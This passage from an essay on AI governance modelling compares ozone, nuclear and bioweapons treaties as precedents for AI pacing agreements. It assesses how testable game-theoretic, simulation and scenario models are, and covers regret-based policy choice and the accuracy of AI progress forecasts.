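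This is a serious problem for agreements on the pace of AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know the exact safety threshold. Real developers don't know what level of capability would be dangerous, and governments never produced the shared risk thresholds they promised in Seoul. Research that estimated the dangerous level more precisely might make an agreement easier to keep. Safety funding and cooperation would then be complements. But years of useful research might have no visible effect on cooperation until the remaining uncertainty was small.

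Governments could also agree on a cautious limit and enforce it without waiting for the answer. In the example with the wide range, a fine of slightly more than 0.7 for each missing unit would be enough to make every country supply its share. That fine is small compared with a loss of 30, but countries would still need someone who could measure the units and collect it.

### Ozone, nuclear weapons and germs

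Three well-known treaties combine limits, checks, help and penalties in very different ways.

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Phase-out of chemicals that destroy ozone | No bombs for new countries; five keep theirs | Complete ban |
| Checks | National reports, plus measurements of the air | International inspectors | No inspectors |
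| Help | Fund for poorer members | Civilian nuclear technology | Little |
| Penalty | Restrictions on trade with non-members | Sanctions and loss of nuclear supplies | Complaint to the UN Security Council |

The Montreal Protocol is the standout success among environmental treaties. *Lessons for COP30* reports that 98% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out worldwide. Members could not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out. Poorer countries had extra time, and from 1990 a fund paid the added costs of switching. China and India joined soon after the fund was created, but the trade restrictions were already in place, so their decisions don't show what either measure would have achieved alone. Each probably made the other more effective, since the restrictions would have looked unfair without the fund, which might not have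 been enough by itself.

Ozone depletion was also an unusually easy problem to solve. Chemical companies could make substitutes, and American officials expected the cuts to pay for themselves even if other countries did nothing. Cheating also leaves traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace, and a government that wants the most capable AI has no harmless substitute to buy.

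Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only about ten have ever built one. The treaty isn't the only reason, because American promises of protection also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons.

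The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop Iraq from running a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later, despite the prospect of sanctions. Inspectors can warn other governments that a country is cheating, but those governments still have to decide how much they will risk to stop it.

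Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, regard non-proliferation, together with norms on use, as the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for governing powerful military technology. They doubt that it would work as well for AI. IAEA inspections apply largely to regional powers, and great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. Inspection can also make some weapons useless, since a cyberweapon, unlike a shell, may stop working once a rival knows about it. However, the AI supply chain has a few chokepoints that governments could control.

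They also find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of weapons and let inspectors into each other's missile sites, which shows that great powers can accept intrusive checks. But both sides kept other missiles that could reach many of the same targets, so the treaty is consistent with that finding. A treaty that slowed the two leading AI powers would require more of them than the nuclear treaties did, because neither would have a substitute that was almost as good.

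The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

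Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. In fact, the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. If he was right about his colleagues' beliefs, the lack of inspection both hid the Soviet breach and let Soviet officials go on believing in an American threat that no longer existed. Inspectors might have corrected that belief, but this would not have helped if Soviet leaders wanted the weapons anyway.

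Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already provides a legal basis for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, but predicts that governments will have difficulty agreeing on new duties.

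Frontier AI should be easier to inspect than biological weapons, as long as it needs enormous data centres. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, and a small one may be enough to make a weapon. If dangerous AI stopped needing so much hardware, a ban on it would depend on the same kind of trust as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

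## How far can the models' predictions be tested?

Most of the policies in the AI models have never been in force anywhere, unlike treaties on ozone and nuclear weapons, which have been in force for decades. Nobody can therefore compare the policies' predicted effects with real ones, but analysts can still test parts of a model, some much more easily than others.

### Logic, inputs and outcomes

A model's conclusions may not follow from its assumptions, its input numbers may be wrong, or the events it predicts may not happen. A model can avoid the first problem and still have the other two. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an example. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need and how fast the available computation was growing, and used these estimates to predict when there would be enough. Computing power did drive progress, as she assumed, but her central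 date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. The structure of the forecast held up, so the error is probably in the numbers.

The five families of model differ in what outsiders can check:

| | Does the conclusion follow? | Are the inputs right? | Do the predictions come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Anyone can check the proof | Payoffs are mostly guesses | Hard to test, because the real race happens once |
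| Evolutionary simulation | Anyone can rerun the rules | Experiments can test how people copy and compete | Testable in a laboratory, less so for companies |
| Macroeconomic simulation | Anyone with the code can rerun it | Statistics cover wages and output, but not the difficulty of full automation | Growth forecasts are testable after some years |
| Written scenario | Readers can only argue about it | Partly, where it extends current trends | Dated events are testable, but a policy's effects only if someone adopts it |
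| Tabletop exercise | Facilitators' rulings replace fixed logic | Depends on who plays | RAND's exercises don't try to predict |

Checking a model's logic is the easiest test and still worth doing, as the apparent mistake with units in Jones's spending formula shows. Laboratory tests can produce strong evidence against a theory, as they did when Pham and colleagues studied human players in the race game.

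### Four numbers nobody has measured

The chance of disaster varies widely between models. Jones's baseline is 1%, Roussel and colleagues use 15% for a state that races and wins, and the AI Futures Project uses 75% in a worked example of full-speed development. These figures don't all describe the same event, and none is based on an experiment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined whether people with good forecasting records agreed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The participants were 169 experts and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events). By the time of the analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk, so we can't use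 it to decide whose estimate to trust.

The speed of safety progress is just as uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1% and to delay no new capability by more than a year. In his scenario, the final AI system is 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months even if all compute goes to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the permitted delay allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

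Gan gets that productivity from two guesses by the AI Futures Project: a 75% risk at full speed and a 40% risk under a stricter regime, which he represents as a one-year pause. Different guesses would give a different productivity, and Gan says nobody has measured it.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause depends heavily on the winner's advantage, but there is no data on that either, because nobody has yet won a race to superintelligence. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier, but this doesn't measure how much such a lead is worth.

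The chance of detecting cheating matters for any agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. The government expects to lose by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. If undetected cheating is worth 90 instead, the chance of detection must exceed 75%.

Those odds can also change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which countries keep adding compute. As compute grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier in less time, which leaves less time to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the agreement can hold only until about month 19. As an illustration, suppose compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root. A project that would take a year with the compute available at the start would take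 just over four months with the compute available 18 months later. Inspections every six months would catch the first project before it finished but could miss the second.

### Changing one input at a time

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and measuring how much its results change. It shows which inputs affect the results enough to be worth debating, but not which input values are correct.

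In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator wants an AI company to spend more compute on safety and must decide whether to take it from customers or from capability research. In the baseline, capability research uses half of the company's compute, and customers can use whatever it frees when development is finished. Taking the extra compute from customers then does less harm, because slowing research would also make them wait longer for the freed compute. But if capability research uses more than 64% of the compute, a small cut to research causes little delay and does less harm than taking the compute from customers.

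Real companies fall on both sides of that threshold. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use. The answer to who should pay for safety, however, is the same whether full-speed development carries a 75% or a 25% chance of catastrophe, so people who strongly disagree about the danger could still agree on that answer.

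Gan mostly changes one input and holds the others at their baseline values. This method is common and its results are easy to read, but it can miss the effects of policies that work only in combination. In another invented example, a deal between two rivals could lower the risk of disaster by up to 40 percentage points. The actual reduction is 40 points multiplied by the chance that the deal holds and by the share of the necessary safety research that scientists finish in time.

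| Reduction in risk, percentage points | 20% of research finished | 80% of research finished |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance that the deal holds | 2 | 8 |
| 75% chance that the deal holds | 6 | 24 |

Starting from the top left, better verification alone adds 4 points and more research funding alone adds 6. An analyst who tested them separately would expect 12 points with both, but the true figure is 24. A government that acts only on gains of, say, 10 points or more would reject each policy on its own and never discover that the pair was worth adopting.

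The remedy is to vary all the inputs together. With ten inputs and three possible values for each, changing one input at a time takes 21 runs, while trying every combination takes 59,049. A computer can easily do that many runs for most of the equations in these models, but nobody can repeat a five-hour tabletop exercise that many times.

### Choosing a mix by its worst regret

Running all the combinations gives an analyst thousands of answers and no obvious way to weigh them. Jones averaged over ten million simulations, but an average depends on the probability the modeller assigns to each value. Deep uncertainty means that the people involved can't agree on those probabilities, or even on the right model.

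Decision making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for such cases. Analysts run several policies through a large number of simulated futures. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails, revise the policy and run the simulations again. They aim for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many futures. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also stresses using several models and involving the people affected. Several models are needed because running the same one more times doesn't correct its mistakes, as is also true of tabletop games.

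An analyst can compare the policies by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved in that future. The analyst finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety with prosperity, with regret in brackets. The light mix has disclosure rules, a small safety budget and no international deal. The national mix has binding standards, a large safety budget and no international deal. The treaty mix adds limits that two rival countries inspect.

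| | AI is fairly harmless | AI is dangerous, cheating is easy to detect | AI is dangerous, cheating is hard to detect | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light mix | 90 (0) | 20 (65) | 20 (30) | 65 |
| National mix | 75 (15) | 55 (30) | 50 (0) | **30** |
| Treaty mix | 50 (40) | 85 (0) | 30 (20) | 40 |

In the middle future, for instance, the treaty mix scores 85 and the national mix 55, so the national mix has a regret of 30. This is the national mix's largest regret in any future, and it is smaller than the largest regret of either other mix.

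Changing one score could overturn the result. If the treaty mix scored 65 instead of 50 in the harmless future, its worst regret would be 25 and it would be the best option under the rule. The rule also doesn't use what people know about probabilities. A government that gave the middle future more than a 43% chance, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would expect a better score from the treaty mix.

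Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option is chosen. Suppose someone adds a complete ban on new AI systems that scores 10, 100 and 45 in the three futures. Its worst regret is 80, which is too high for it to be chosen. But it raises the best score in the middle future to 100, which increases the national mix's worst regret to 45. The treaty mix's worst regret stays at 40, which is now the lowest.

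The choice of futures is open to the same kind of manipulation, intended or not. In a reply to comments under *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a defender of the method agrees that this choice can be arbitrary but points to research on how to choose better. So it seems wise to treat the table of regrets as the result and the final ranking as a starting point for argument.

### Has anyone tried this for AI policy?

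*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal, proposes building a shared software model of AI governance that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt it and test their plans on it, perhaps with help from a consultancy. The proposal deliberately caricatures ordinary scenario planning as preparing for a board game by working out the opponent's most likely sequence of moves, so that the first unexpected move makes the preparation useless. It also lists three things China might do to Taiwan and four things that might then happen to Taiwan's chip factories, which makes 12 combinations without counting possible US responses.

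Plans built this way include signposts, events that should prompt an organisation to switch to another plan. A signpost helps only if people see it early enough, but governments and companies keep many of the relevant events secret. Another risk, according to the proposal, is that think tanks using the same model would share its errors, whereas their mistakes are now at least partly independent.

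The proposal reported no known attempts to do this for AI governance. Gan has since done something close to it for a single policy lever, how a company divides its compute. In his model, a regulator must set the division before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities for how it works and looks for the division with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the probability under the division a fully informed regulator would choose.

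In the ten of 13 cases where safety research does not also make AI more capable, a modest limit on the loss of services to customers keeps the fixed rule's regret, or how far it falls short of the informed choice, to at most 0.15 percentage points. In the other three, the regret reaches 5.9 points if customers can later use all the freed compute. Finding out in advance whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate that regret, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. Researchers can use this result to decide which unknown to study first, which is perhaps the method's most useful contribution at present.

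A rule with small regret can still be dangerous. If the danger continues after development ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, and its regret is small only because the alternatives are about as bad. The exercise also includes only one company and one regulator, with no rival that responds, so it can't compare mixes of regulation, investment and cooperation. Nobody seems to have published a version that can.

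The same reasoning applies to how governments write rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to act early, scale up quickly and adjust as conditions change. Paz wants governments to treat regulations as hypotheses to test and revise. Both approaches suit an uncertain world, but they depend on having time to revise a rule after a mistake.

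### How low is the regret of a "low-regret" list?

Policymakers don't need a large simulation to look for measures they are unlikely to regret. Fist and colleagues did this for the Institute for Progress in August 2026, after AI company employees called for tools to pace development. They wanted measures that target only AI work capable of serious and irreversible harm and hold back the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Each measure also had to be cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

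Fist and colleagues found 23 measures they think qualify. For example, the Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and $80 million a year for an early-warning system for new pathogens. The warning system would help against natural epidemics even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, especially since governments might regulate badly.

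Their test mostly covers what happens if the danger turns out to be small. Regret also includes what a government loses by doing too little if the danger is large. The light mix in the invented table loses the least in a harmless world but has the highest regret of all the options. None of the 23 measures would itself require anyone to slow down, so a government that adopted the whole list and then stopped could still regret it badly. The list makes more sense as preparation for a later decision, which is how its writers present it.

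Some items on the list are also less safe than their label suggests. The list includes both tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and joint work with China on managing risks. The institute expects a longer American lead to provide time and bargaining power. But the controls might instead make China less willing to cooperate, in which case they could be harmful. The list includes no estimate of how likely this is.

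The models lack measured odds of detecting violations of an agreement on how compute is used. The technology for verifying compute use is immature, and barely 50 people worldwide work on it. The Institute for Progress suggests a contest that could provide the first measurements. Teams would receive small computing clusters, sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team cheated. The results would probably overstate the odds of detection, because a national intelligence service would be harder to catch than a contest team, but they would still be better than a guess.

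### How AI forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score than forecasts of policy. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares predictions, including his own, with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

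| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% solved by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, on combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters, on the length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
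| Over 1,000 AI researchers, on AI solving a major open problem in maths | Around 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, on the leading company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, although forecasters underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median expert forecast was 0.60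 million.

Moving every AI date earlier to correct for past errors would therefore be rash. The misses in the table all come from the same short period and largely from the same cause, so they are closer to a single mistake than to dozens of independent ones. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last.

Scenarios with fixed dates can place events too early or too late. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. At that pace, an event it placed two years after the start would arrive after 27 to 34 months. Governments that relied on slower forecasts would be much less prepared, because events would arrive sooner than they expected. The deal that *AI 2040* places in 2029 may be too late by its writers' own November estimates. A policy that takes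 effect when AI reaches a certain capability, as Gan suggests for his compute rules, would still work if the forecast date were wrong. But it would need a measurement that governments and companies accept, and the thresholds promised in Seoul show how hard that is to get.

Accurately predicting the pace of AI progress doesn't validate a scenario's policy advice. *AI 2027* could be right about every product release but wrong about whether a slowdown would prevent disaster. Predictions about a policy's effects are conditional, so nobody can test them until someone adopts the policy.

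Researchers could test smaller conditional predictions. To test his, Gan says they would need to know how much compute goes to research, how much customers use and how much sits idle, how fast capability grows, and how much particular safety work lowers the assessed danger. Even the first is hard to obtain. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relies on rough labels from a single week. The auditors companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord could collect better figures, though the accord doesn't call for this.

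### Can a story count as evidence?

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A, wrote the story in which it works and estimated its chance of success. The project is open about this, and its estimates for the rival plans may be honest. But people who have spent months solving a plan's problems will know that plan's solutions better than those in other plans, and they have strong reasons to find their own solutions convincing. It would be useful to compare the project's estimates with ratings from people who favour a shutdown or a race.

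Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. A scenario with ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening as written. It may still seem more plausible than a one-line prediction because each step explains the next.

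In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes another objection from the writer Casey Mock, who says forecasters of AI doom treat politics as stable and people as "game pieces" who respond sensibly to good arguments, leaving out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalry. This is a fair warning about method, but it applies at least as much to a payoff table, which leaves out a government's moods entirely. A scenario can include a reckless minister if its writers choose to. The problem with *AI 2040* is that its main story needs leaders to behave unusually well for eleven years.

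The best defence of scenarios is that they make a plan easier to criticize. "Negotiate a verified slowdown" sounds reasonable but gives critics few details to examine. Once the AI Futures Project had described the plan year by year, readers could more easily see gaps that the abstract version shared, such as missing decision procedures and weak safeguards in the first years.

Scenarios can reveal flaws in a plan more easily than they can show that it would work. One step that can't work is enough to show that the plan needs repair, but a story in which every step works shows only that its writers could imagine success. Scenarios would be stronger evidence if opponents of the plan wrote some of them. Plan A's supporters would probably learn more from a detailed account of its collapse in the third year, written by someone who expects it to collapse, than from another revision of their own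 scenario.
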